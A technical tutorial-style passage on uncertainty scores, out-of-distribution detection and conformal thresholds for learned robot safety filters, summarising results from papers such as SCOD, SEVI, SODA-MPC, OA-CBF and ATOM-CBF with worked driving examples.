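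Both scores depend on an encoder, the part of the network that computes φ. An encoder trained to predict stopping distance on dry roads could ignore wheel speed, since ground speed is enough. It would then give the skid the same features as normal driving at 5 m/s, so any distance computed from those features would be the same for both. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, called feature collapse, and traces it partly to the training objective.

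A classifier can have good test accuracy even if its features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that both classify a simple two-dimensional dataset with about 99% accuracy. One has strongly correlated features for the two classes, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

One remedy is to require inputs that are far apart to have features that are far apart. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped unless this constraint was applied. The constraint helps only if distances between raw inputs are meaningful. Even then, feature density alone is not enough to show that a prediction is correct, according to experiments cited in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

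### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction score compresses an input or its features and measures what the compression loses. In the version that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier test, principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the training features vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix P, the reconstructed features and the score are

φ̂(x) = μ + PPᵀ(φ(x) − μ), score(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖.

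If the compression keeps only the direction along which ground speed and wheel speed match, normal driving at 15 m/s has an error of zero and the skid has an error of 2.1. But a car travelling at 60 m/s with its wheels turning at the same speed also has an error of zero. The score measures only how far a sample is from the line where the two speeds match, so it would admit samples at speeds far above any in the recordings. The Mahalanobis distance would flag that car, though only mildly, at about 6.4.

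### Scores that need a second training task

Random network distillation starts with a network g whose weights are random and never change. Engineers train a second network ĝ to reproduce g's output on the training data, then use its error on a new query as the score:

score(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The error should be small near the training data and larger elsewhere, since ĝ was trained to match g only on that data. The method needs no labels and only two networks. It fails when ĝ generalises too well. If both networks were straight-line functions of speed, two recordings at different speeds would be enough for ĝ to match g exactly, and the error would be zero even at unfamiliar speeds.

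Another option is to train a classifier to recognise unfamiliar states. The recordings contain only familiar states, so engineers must generate unfamiliar ones. Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, do this for navigation by choosing points on the line through two recorded states, either between or beyond them. They assume that an agent can reach only the points that match recorded states. That is reasonable in a maze, where a point halfway between two corridors may be inside a wall. For the car, averaging states at 12 and 18 m/s would teach the classifier to label normal driving at 15 m/s as unfamiliar.

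### Curvature

A curvature score measures how much the prediction for x could change if the network's weights changed in ways that barely affect its predictions on the training data. A large possible change means that the training data do not determine the prediction for x. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents a version called SCOD, which works on a single network that has already been trained.

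Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. For a network with one numerical output and noise of variance 1, the SCOD score is

score(x) = ½ g(x)ᵀ (Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ + I/(2ε²))⁻¹ g(x),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε sets how far the weights could plausibly vary before any data arrive. The score is low if g(x) points in directions that the training gradients cover and high if it points elsewhere. For other kinds of output, Fisher information, which measures how small weight changes alter the predicted distribution, replaces the products of gradients.

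Suppose a straight-line model, a + cv, learns stopping distance from 100 recordings spread evenly between 0 and 5 m/s. Its gradient is (1, v). With ε = 1, the score is about 0.005 at 2.5 m/s and 0.37 at 15 m/s, so the method correctly ranks 15 m/s as less familiar. But the score covers only small changes to the trained model. At 15 m/s, it corresponds to an uncertainty of about 0.6 metres, while the best-fitting line is wrong by about 15 metres because the true relationship is a curve.

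The matrix in the formula has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Sharma and colleagues keep only the most important directions and estimate them in one pass through the data. This shortcut can only raise the score, so it makes the rule more cautious.

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with ensembles of five networks on six tasks, including one with images from a camera on an aircraft's wing. SCOD often matched or beat the ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, SCOD applied to the whole network had an AUROC above 0.9 but did worse than the uncertainty in the classifier's own output. Detection improved when SCOD used only the last 15% of the layers. They suspect that early layers compute generic features that suit most natural images and so reveal little about novelty.

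### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. Instead of a mean and a variance, it outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances: the expected mean m, the strength of evidence ν behind it, and α and β, which describe the noise. For α above 1,

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1), epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

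Dividing by ν makes epistemic variance fall as evidence grows. An evidential network could represent the disagreeing ensemble in the stopping-distance example with ν = 0.56, which splits a total variance of 1 into 0.36 and 0.64. It could represent the agreeing ensemble with a very large ν.

The training data alone do not determine how to split the variance between epistemic uncertainty and noise. The likelihood of an observed outcome depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν, which, for a given α, fixes the total variance but not how much of it is epistemic. The split therefore depends on a penalty. The penalty in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) multiplies the prediction error by 2ν + α, which discourages high evidence where predictions are wrong. Noise also causes prediction errors, so this penalty can lower the evidence at states that are well represented in the data but have unpredictable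 outcomes. Far from the training data, ν is also an extrapolation.

Shithil and Liu checked whether their network's epistemic variance depends on the amount of training data. They trained the network on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one region where a robot tends to fail, then tested it on 50 other recordings from the same region. The variance fell each time they added training data.

### Results from robot control

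An engineer using any of these scores must choose a threshold above which an input counts as unfamiliar. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) object that common measures of ensemble disagreement are not calibrated. A variance of 0.01 m², for instance, does not correspond to any stated probability that a query is familiar. Their system, SODA-MPC, uses the spectral norm of the ensemble's covariance as its score, though they note that the trace would also work. It then uses conformal prediction to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate.

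In the SODA-MPC simulations, ten small networks predict a pedestrian's path and a car plans around it. If the score exceeds the threshold, the car ignores the prediction and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at top speed. The researchers tested the car with ordinary pedestrians and with ones who suddenly ran straight at it. With a target false-alarm rate of about 4%, the detector had an actual rate of 4.4% and caught 91.3% of the unusual behaviour. SODA-MPC avoided every collision, while a car that always followed the networks' predictions hit the running pedestrians. However, with ordinary pedestrians, SODA-MPC got past in only 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the other car.

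The score worked less well with Trajectron++, a larger predictor trained on real traffic. It flagged 211 of 230 altered paths but also 869 of 6,230 ordinary ones, or 13.9%. This is higher than the roughly 4% false alarm rate the threshold allowed at each time step because a single alarm flagged the whole path. Disagreement also rose less sharply than with the small networks, perhaps because training encourages this predictor's alternative forecasts to differ. Someone running at a car is an extreme case, so these detection rates may not hold for subtler changes.

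In SEVI, a robot learns by trial and error while an evidential network estimates the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation and the epistemic variance of that estimate. If either is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. Shithil and Liu compared SEVI's uncertainty estimates with those of an ensemble and of dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The table shows results for a real robot arm inserting a USB plug, first in familiar conditions and then with distracting objects and rearranged cables. Calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it is right.

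| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar conditions | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, shifted conditions | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error, familiar conditions | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error, shifted conditions | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Time per decision (ms) | 4.2 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The ensemble ranked cases almost as well as SEVI, but its confidence was much less accurate. An acceptance rule needs only a good ranking when engineers set its threshold from held-out data, so SEVI's advantage for this use is smaller than the calibration figures suggest.

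Shithil and Liu also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs passed. In shifted conditions on the USB task, SEVI scored 0.74, the ensemble 0.64 and dropout 0.58. SEVI without its epistemic variance scored 0.59, about the same as an ordinary risk estimate, so the gain came from including that variance. The full system still detected only 57% of the unsafe runs.

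Adding the uncertainty test also cut the average number of unsafe events during training on the USB task from 32 to 15. The averages cover three training sessions per method, each three hours long. The researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so thresholds can't be set this way for a system with no recorded failures.

### Whether any score wins generally

No score has performed best across all models and kinds of data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on two kinds of image network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on mildly unfamiliar images, while scores based on feature geometry did better on very unfamiliar ones. The researchers also adapted pretrained vision transformers, a newer design. On these, reconstruction error and related scores were among the best at every level of unfamiliarity.

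Small changes to a method can matter as much as the choice of method family. The Mahalanobis distance, computed after rescaling all feature vectors to the same length, was rarely among the best scores on small image collections. But on ImageNet, this rescaled version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the original.

Some scores do worse than chance when the subject matter changes. *SABRE* (2026) tests detectors on natural images and on images of tissue, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Scores based on confidence or on matching images to concepts worked well on natural images, but on tissue they ranked familiar samples as more unusual than the real outliers. The Mahalanobis distance remained reliable. Averaging all the detectors did not solve the problem, because the reversed scores cancelled out the reliable ones.

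Better features may make the choice of detector less important. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the Mahalanobis distance matches or slightly beats a more complex detector on features from DINOv3, a family of large pretrained vision models. The differences between detectors shrink as the models grow. Together with the tissue results, this makes the Mahalanobis distance on large pretrained features a sensible first choice for images.

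Scores that measure unfamiliarity are less dependable on robots. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) used several scores to predict when robot policies would fail, both on tasks the detectors had seen and on new ones. They computed the scores from the internal features of OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. The table gives balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) in simulation, first on seen tasks and then on unseen ones.

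| Score | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.70 |
| Distance to clusters after compression | 0.53, 0.49 | 0.59, 0.46 | 0.64, 0.62 |
| Random network distillation | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.71, 0.52 | 0.63, 0.55 |
| Flow-based score | 0.66, 0.55 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.62, 0.67 |

On seen tasks, the nearest-neighbour score was the best of the five for OpenVLA and the worst for the other two policies. A new task is unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well, and accuracy fell on unseen tasks in 12 of the 15 comparisons. A detector that Park and colleagues trained to recognise failures did better on unseen tasks for all three policies, with 0.83, 0.89 and 0.71.

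A single score also gives little indication of why a sample is unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of unfamiliar image, including flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated each kind from familiar images, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. An engineer could not tell from a rejected driving sample's score whether the car was skidding or the camera was upside down.

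Ideally, engineers could choose a score without examples of the unfamiliar inputs they hope to catch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well from how tightly a network's training features cluster by class. They fitted the method to one convolutional network design and applied it to another, where it shortlisted about 8 of the 22 scores. The best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the best fixed choice and the best of all 22. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

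## Setting the threshold and what it guarantees

A score ranks samples by unfamiliarity, but an acceptance rule also needs a threshold. Conformal prediction lets engineers choose a threshold that rejects familiar samples no more often than a rate they set in advance. The method needs only familiar data, but it puts no limit on how many unfamiliar samples are accepted.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

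Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a network gives each of 1,000 states an 80% chance of being safe, about 800 of them should be safe. The calibration errors in the comparison of SEVI with dropout and ensembles measure how far each method's probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

A calibrated threshold limits one error rate, for example by rejecting at most 5% of familiar samples. The score need not be a probability. If engineers multiply every disagreement score by 1,000, the threshold rises by the same factor and the rule admits the same samples.

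*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses "well-calibrated" in this second sense, for a detector whose false-alarm rate stays at or near a chosen limit. One of its test cases is a simulated emergency braking system in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images. Heavy rain in the images can distort the estimate enough to cause a collision.

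Neither kind of calibration is enough to make a system useful. If half the states are safe, a network that gives every state a 50% chance of being safe has perfectly calibrated probabilities, but its output can't be used to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose engineers keep 99 recorded drives out of training and compute one score for each. They want to reject at most 5% of new drives of the same kind. They sort the 99 scores, take the 95th smallest as the threshold, and accept a new drive if its score is no higher.

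The proof uses only the rank of the new drive's score among all 100 scores, which are the new one and the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 drives are exchangeable, reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (assuming no ties). It exceeds the threshold only if at least 95 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be 96 or higher. Five of the 100 ranks meet that condition, so the probability of a false rejection is 5%.

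For n calibration scores and a target false-rejection rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, Q₍ₖ₎, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. The same argument gives

P(Q_new ≤ Q₍ₖ₎) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise the acceptance rate. If there are too few calibration drives, k exceeds n and the threshold is infinite, so the rule accepts everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 drives, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score.

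Kim and colleagues give this proof for the Jensen-Rényi divergence, but it works for any score fixed before calibration. It requires exchangeability, which is weaker than independence, but the scores can follow any distribution and the network can be inaccurate. For example, 100 drives on one unknown road surface are not independent, since they all depend on that surface, but they may still be exchangeable because their order carries no information.

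Exchangeability fails if the calibration drives were on dry roads and the new one is on ice. It also fails if engineers calibrate on drives they used for training. The networks' predictions tend to differ less on training data, so the scores for those drives would be too low, and the resulting threshold would reject more than 5% of new familiar drives.

Cai and Koutsoukos express the test as a p-value, the share of calibration examples that score at least as high as the new input. Their detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below the chosen limit. With 99 examples and a 5% limit, this is the same as using the 95th smallest score as the threshold. They note that an alarm may mean that the input comes from a different distribution, that it is a rare example from the familiar one, or that the training examples were not independent draws from a single distribution.

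### How much the actual rate varies

The 5% figure is an average over both the new drive and the calibration set. Once engineers pick a particular set of 99 drives, the threshold is fixed, and it may accept more or less than 95% of familiar drives.

The spread of the acceptance rate follows from replacing each score with the fraction of familiar drives that score below it. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For independent drives, the acceptance rate is then the 95th smallest of 99 independent uniform numbers. For the rate to equal x, 94 of the other numbers must lie below x and four above, so its density is proportional to x⁹⁴(1 − x)⁴. This is the Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

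About nine in ten calibration sets therefore give an acceptance rate between 91% and 98%. In about 44% of sets, the rule rejects more than 5% of familiar drives. An engineer who wants more assurance about a particular set can use the 98th smallest score as the threshold instead, which reduces the 44% to about 4%. This higher threshold also lets more unfamiliar drives through.

More calibration data narrows the spread. Kim and colleagues calibrated on 200,000 simulated trajectories for each robot, enough to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.05 percentage points.

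### From time steps to whole trajectories

The derivation gives each drive one score, but most systems compute a score at every time step. These steps cannot be pooled and treated as separate calibration examples, because steps within a drive are not exchangeable. Each state depends on the ones before it. For example, a car that brakes smoothly might pass through 10, 9.5 and 9 m/s. Shuffling the steps of the whole drive would produce jumps in speed that no car could reproduce.

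Pooling also overstates the amount of independent data. Ninety-nine drives of 100 steps each contain 9,900 scores. If the scores were independent, the acceptance rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. But if every step in a drive has nearly the same score, the 9,900 scores carry little more information than 99, and the standard deviation stays near 2.2 percentage points.

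The error rate per step also doesn't determine the error rate per drive. If a rule rejects 5% of familiar steps, the rejected steps might all belong to 5% of the drives, or they might be spread across every drive. If they are spread across every drive, a system that discards any drive with an alarm would discard them all. This is why the SODA-MPC detector flagged so many ordinary Trajectron++ paths.

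One remedy is to keep only the largest score from each trajectory, as Kim and colleagues do in Online Adaptive CBF (OA-CBF). They then apply the rank argument to these maxima. With a 5% target, there is at least a 95% chance that the score of a new trajectory from the familiar distribution stays below the threshold at every step.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a quantile within each trajectory. Its system, UNISafe, trains a safety filter to avoid transitions that a world model cannot predict reliably. The world model is a learned model of how observations change after an action. If the rule tolerates 5% of steps within a trajectory, the trajectory's score is the 95th percentile of its step scores. UNISafe then ranks the trajectory scores to set the threshold. If the rule also tolerates 5% of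 trajectories, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps in a new in-distribution trajectory fall below the threshold.

The choice between the maximum rule and the quantile rule matters when scores are noisy. Suppose every step in the calibration drives scores about 0.2, except that five of the 99 drives each contain a single spike of 0.9. Those spikes are the five largest maxima, so the 95th smallest maximum, which the maximum rule uses as its threshold, is 0.9. Isolated spikes do not affect the quantile rule, so its threshold is near 0.2. An unfamiliar drive that scores a steady 0.5 would pass the maximum rule but fail the quantile rule.

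That sensitivity comes with a weaker guarantee for individual steps. Up to 5% of familiar trajectories may break the quantile rule's limit, possibly at every step, and the rest may still have up to 5% of their steps rejected. Together, these could lead to the rejection of up to 9.75% of familiar steps (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05). The quantile rule therefore suits a system that can drop single steps with little loss, while the maximum better suits one that abandons a trajectory at the first alarm.

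Cai and Koutsoukos instead combine several p-values before raising an alarm. They warn that a detector based on single p-values could produce enough false alarms to disrupt the system. For a camera that takes ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean one every two seconds on average. One version of their method uses a generative model to produce several variants of the current image and calculates a p-value for each.

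Each p-value then contributes a factor to a running product, which grows only if many of the p-values are small. In one form of the product, the factor is 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when the p-values are uniformly distributed, as they should be for familiar inputs. Three p-values of 0.01 give a product of 125, whereas one of 0.01 and two of 0.64 give only about 2.

### A calibrated threshold in a working filter

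OA-CBF uses its threshold to decide which barrier settings a robot may try. In the braking barrier, the setting κ controls how early the car must slow down. At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the car must brake at 4 m/s² if κ is 1 but only 2 m/s² if κ is 3. Both settings are safe because this car's barrier is exact. For robots with no known valid barrier, a high setting can lead to a state where no available action satisfies the barrier condition, and a low setting can make the robot needlessly slow.

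At each update, OA-CBF generates a batch of candidate settings close to the current one. For each candidate, four networks predict a safety loss, which grows as the barrier condition comes closer to failing, and the time the robot would spend barely moving. The system then applies two tests.

1. It discards the candidate if the Jensen-Rényi divergence between the networks' predictions exceeds the conformal threshold.
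2. It discards the candidate if any network's average over the worst 1% of its predicted safety losses exceeds a fixed limit. For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this average is μ + 2.67σ.

The first test deals with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty. The system then picks the candidate with the least predicted delay from those that pass both tests.

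Kim and colleagues tested the system on four simulated robots: a unicycle-like vehicle, two quadrotor models and a bicycle-like vehicle. They ran each method on 1,000 cases per robot, with 24 to 60 obstacles and several levels of sensor noise. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal. The optimal-decay methods adjust the setting as part of the control optimisation, and BarrierNet is a neural network that predicts settings directly.

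| Method | Unicycle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low setting | 22.7 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| Fixed high setting | 16.7 | 1.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Optimal decay, one step | 0.4 | 0.0 | Not applicable | 0.0 |
| Optimal decay, planning ahead | 26.1 | 0.0 | 93.1 | Not tested |
| BarrierNet | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| OA-CBF | 93.6 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 93.4 |

OA-CBF had no collisions in these runs. On the unicycle, the fixed high setting failed mostly because the filter could find no action that met its constraints, which happened in 82.5% of runs. The fixed low setting led to collisions in 42.9% of unicycle runs. In a separate simulation of an aircraft slowing from cruising flight to a hover, the aircraft landed in about 10 seconds with OA-CBF and about 13.5 seconds with the low setting, and it crashed with the high setting.

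It is unclear how much the conformal threshold contributed to these results. Kim and colleagues did not run the system without the disagreement test or measure how often the test rejected familiar candidates. On three of the robots, the fixed settings also ran in a different kind of filter, one that plans several steps ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting the setting.

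The 95% guarantee may not hold in these tests either. The calibration trajectories used randomly chosen settings, but in operation the system picks the most promising candidate from each batch. Some test layouts were also deliberately made different from the training layouts. Both undermine exchangeability. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantees do not ensure the filter always has a feasible action. If no candidate passes both tests, the system can gradually lower the current setting, but this fallback has no safety guarantee.

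### How many unfamiliar samples get through

Even when exchangeability holds, a bound on false rejection does not limit false acceptance. For example, the rank argument still applies if the scores are random numbers, so the conformal threshold accepts 95% of familiar samples, but it also accepts 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 samples contains 300 unfamiliar ones, and the threshold accepts 95% of the 700 familiar samples, or 665. The accepted set then consists of those 665 plus however many of the 300 unfamiliar samples the detector fails to reject.

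| | Random score | Catches 60% | Catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar samples accepted | 665 | 665 | 665 |
| Unfamiliar samples accepted | 285 | 120 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted samples | 30% | 15.3% | 2.2% |

In general, if u is the unfamiliar share of the pool, d the share of unfamiliar samples caught and δ the false-rejection rate, the unfamiliar share of the accepted samples is

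u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)(1 − δ)].

Calibration on familiar data fixes only δ. Both u and d depend on unfamiliar samples, which the calibration set does not contain. In the experiments described earlier, d ranged from over 90% for SODA-MPC's running pedestrians to an average below 40% for confidence thresholds on ImageNet. If d were 40%, 21% of the accepted set in this example would be unfamiliar.

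Engineers can reduce contamination by setting a stricter threshold, which also rejects more of the familiar samples. If familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 60% of unfamiliar samples at a 5% false-rejection rate catches about 85% at a 20% rate. This change reduces the unfamiliar share of the accepted set from 15% to 7% but rejects another 105 familiar samples.

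Contamination also differs from the share of wrong labels, because a sample's familiarity doesn't determine whether its label is correct. To limit a particular kind of wrong label, engineers need calibration examples of that mistake.

### Calibrating on hazards

If engineers have recordings of hazardous actions, they can apply the rank argument to those instead. Suppose a score rises with predicted danger and a filter accepts an action only if its score is below a threshold. With n held-out hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest hazard score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. A new hazard from the same distribution then scores below the threshold with probability at most δ. A permitted miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 held-out hazards.

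This bounds false acceptance but not the number of safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied how that number depends on the features available to the filter. If feature collapse makes a safe state and a dangerous one look the same, a filter that rarely accepts the dangerous one will also rarely accept the safe one.

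Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by grouping recorded transitions into cells with similar features and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in a cell containing at least one hazard. For example, if three cells hold 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions, and the second and third also hold 1 and 20 hazards, the overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%.

They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with the safe transitions in it, but it can accept all the other cells.

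The researchers tested the idea with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A block sat in a random position, which the camera images showed but the ball's position and speed readings did not. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched the block or a wall during the action or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the recorded transitions were hazardous.

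Mootz and colleagues compared features from a world model trained without safety labels, a world model trained with them, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They trained a classifier on each set of features and calibrated each one to accept at most 2% of hazards. Because actions within an episode are related, they used only one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes, which made the threshold the 11th smallest score. They then had a planner steer the ball to a goal with each classifier as the filter.

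| Measure | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
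| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the one with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block.

The guarantee's 2% limit is an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it while missing many hazards of one kind, such as the block hazards. The features of the world model trained without labels contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on this world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, and in 116 pairs it accepted the action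 in both.

The limit also applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a planner makes ten hazardous proposals in an episode, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 20%.

The overlap depends heavily on the size of the cells. With twice as many feature groups, it fell to 84–86% for the first world model and 37% for the separate encoder. If every transition had its own cell, it would be zero. The overlap also isn't a lower limit on the share of safe actions a trained classifier refuses, because the classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell. That is why the first filter refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also didn't rank all three designs correctly, since the world model trained with labels had slightly less overlap than the one trained without them but refused slightly more safe actions.

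The experiment covered one maze and one basic world model. The 2% bound does not formally apply to a planner's proposals, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner chooses its actions to reach a goal. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### When new data differ from the calibration data

A filter may also have to act on unfamiliar inputs. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes a filter for robots that estimate their position relative to an obstacle from laser scans or camera images. When an input is unfamiliar, the filter keeps operating but allows for a larger error in the estimate.

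Conformal prediction is a standard way to set such an error margin. Engineers divide each calibration error by the uncertainty score for the same input, take a high quantile of the ratios, and multiply that quantile by the score of each new input. Yun and Azizan give two reasons for not claiming the usual guarantee. First, it holds only when new data come from the calibration distribution, and their filter is meant for data from outside it. Second, there is no reason to expect an epistemic uncertainty score to track the quantiles of the error.

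The margin for an input is its uncertainty score multiplied by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration data. For example, if the worst case was an error of 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, an input with a score of 0.5 gets a margin of 1 metre and one with a score of 3 gets 6 metres. The filter tightens its barrier condition in proportion to the margin. This is a rule of thumb, because errors on unfamiliar inputs could grow faster than the uncertainty score.

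The largest ratio is sensitive to outliers because a near-zero uncertainty score can turn a modest error into a very large ratio. Yun and Azizan therefore drop calibration samples whose scores lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. When they widened the limit to five standard deviations, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

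Those runs used a simulated small racing car whose perception network was trained on small circular obstacles and tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Yun and Azizan compared an ordinary barrier filter with two versions of ATOM-CBF, one that used the curvature score SCOD and one that used an ensemble of five networks. A car counts as deadlocked if it stops short of the goal without colliding.

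| Result over 1,000 runs | Ordinary filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Deadlocked | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Not applicable | 0.956 | 0.997 |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar obstacles better than SCOD but produced a worse controller. This filter multiplies each score by a fixed ratio, so the size of the scores matters as well as their ranking. SCOD's average score on the unfamiliar obstacles was about 2.5 times its average on familiar data. The ensemble's scores were often at least ten times higher, which made its margins so wide that the car usually stopped.

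A run without collisions can still have incorrect margins. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle lay within the margin at only 20.6% of time steps, and the true heading at 54.4%. In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained on clear scenes encountered a cube in fog-like conditions. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. But it had no goal to reach, so a filter that simply stopped it would also have avoided every collision.

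## Letting a model label only states it knows

Engineers with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones often train a model on the labelled examples and let it label the rest, which is called semi-supervised learning. Any wrong labels the model assigns become training targets, so later training can reinforce the mistakes. A common safeguard is to accept a label only where the model seems reliable. Yu and colleagues apply it to the moments before a recorded collision, when it is unclear whether the robot could still have avoided the crash.

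### Labelling the moments before a collision

Yu and colleagues sort recorded states into three sets. States from collision-free drives go into the safe set, collision states into the unsafe set, and states from the nine time steps before a collision into an unlabelled set. Cautious drives stay well away from the safety boundary, so their labels are little help in locating it. The unlabelled states are more useful because they often come from aggressive driving close to the boundary or beyond it.

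Labelling these states would be easy with a valid barrier B. Let f(o, u) be the state that follows state o after action u. If the robot has not collided in o and some action makes B(f(o, u)) positive, the robot can enter the barrier's safe set in one step and stay there, so o is safe. A barrier still in training doesn't guarantee this. If the recordings don't cover o, they probably don't cover the states one step away either, and the barrier's values there are extrapolations.

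Yu and colleagues therefore label o safe only if some action leads to a next state x′ where B(x′) is positive and x′ passes a rejection test meant to identify in-distribution states. Because the test applies to the next state rather than the action, an action that no driver tried can still lead to a safe label, provided that f predicts its result accurately.

Trying every action would be slow, so another network, called the actor, proposes one. Training pushes the actor towards the action whose next state has the highest barrier value among those that pass the test. If even that action fails to meet both conditions, no other action can, and the method labels o unsafe. This reasoning holds only for a perfect actor. The real one minimises a sum,

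−B(x′) + [c − R₁(x′)]₊ + [1 − c − R₂(x′)]₊,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores in the rejection test, c sets their thresholds, and [z]₊ is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The actor can therefore trade a shortfall of 0.3 in a score for a gain of 0.5 in the barrier value. It may then propose an action that fails the test when another would have passed, and a safe state gets an unsafe label.

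In the simulations, training runs for 2,000 iterations, each with these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled safe states and a batch of labelled unsafe states.
2. From the 200th iteration onwards, also draw a batch of unlabelled states. The delay keeps a barely trained barrier from assigning labels.
3. For each unlabelled state, compute the next state under the actor's action. Add the original state to the safe batch if the next state meets both conditions, and to the unsafe batch otherwise.
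4. Update the rejection test, the actor and the barrier using the enlarged batches.

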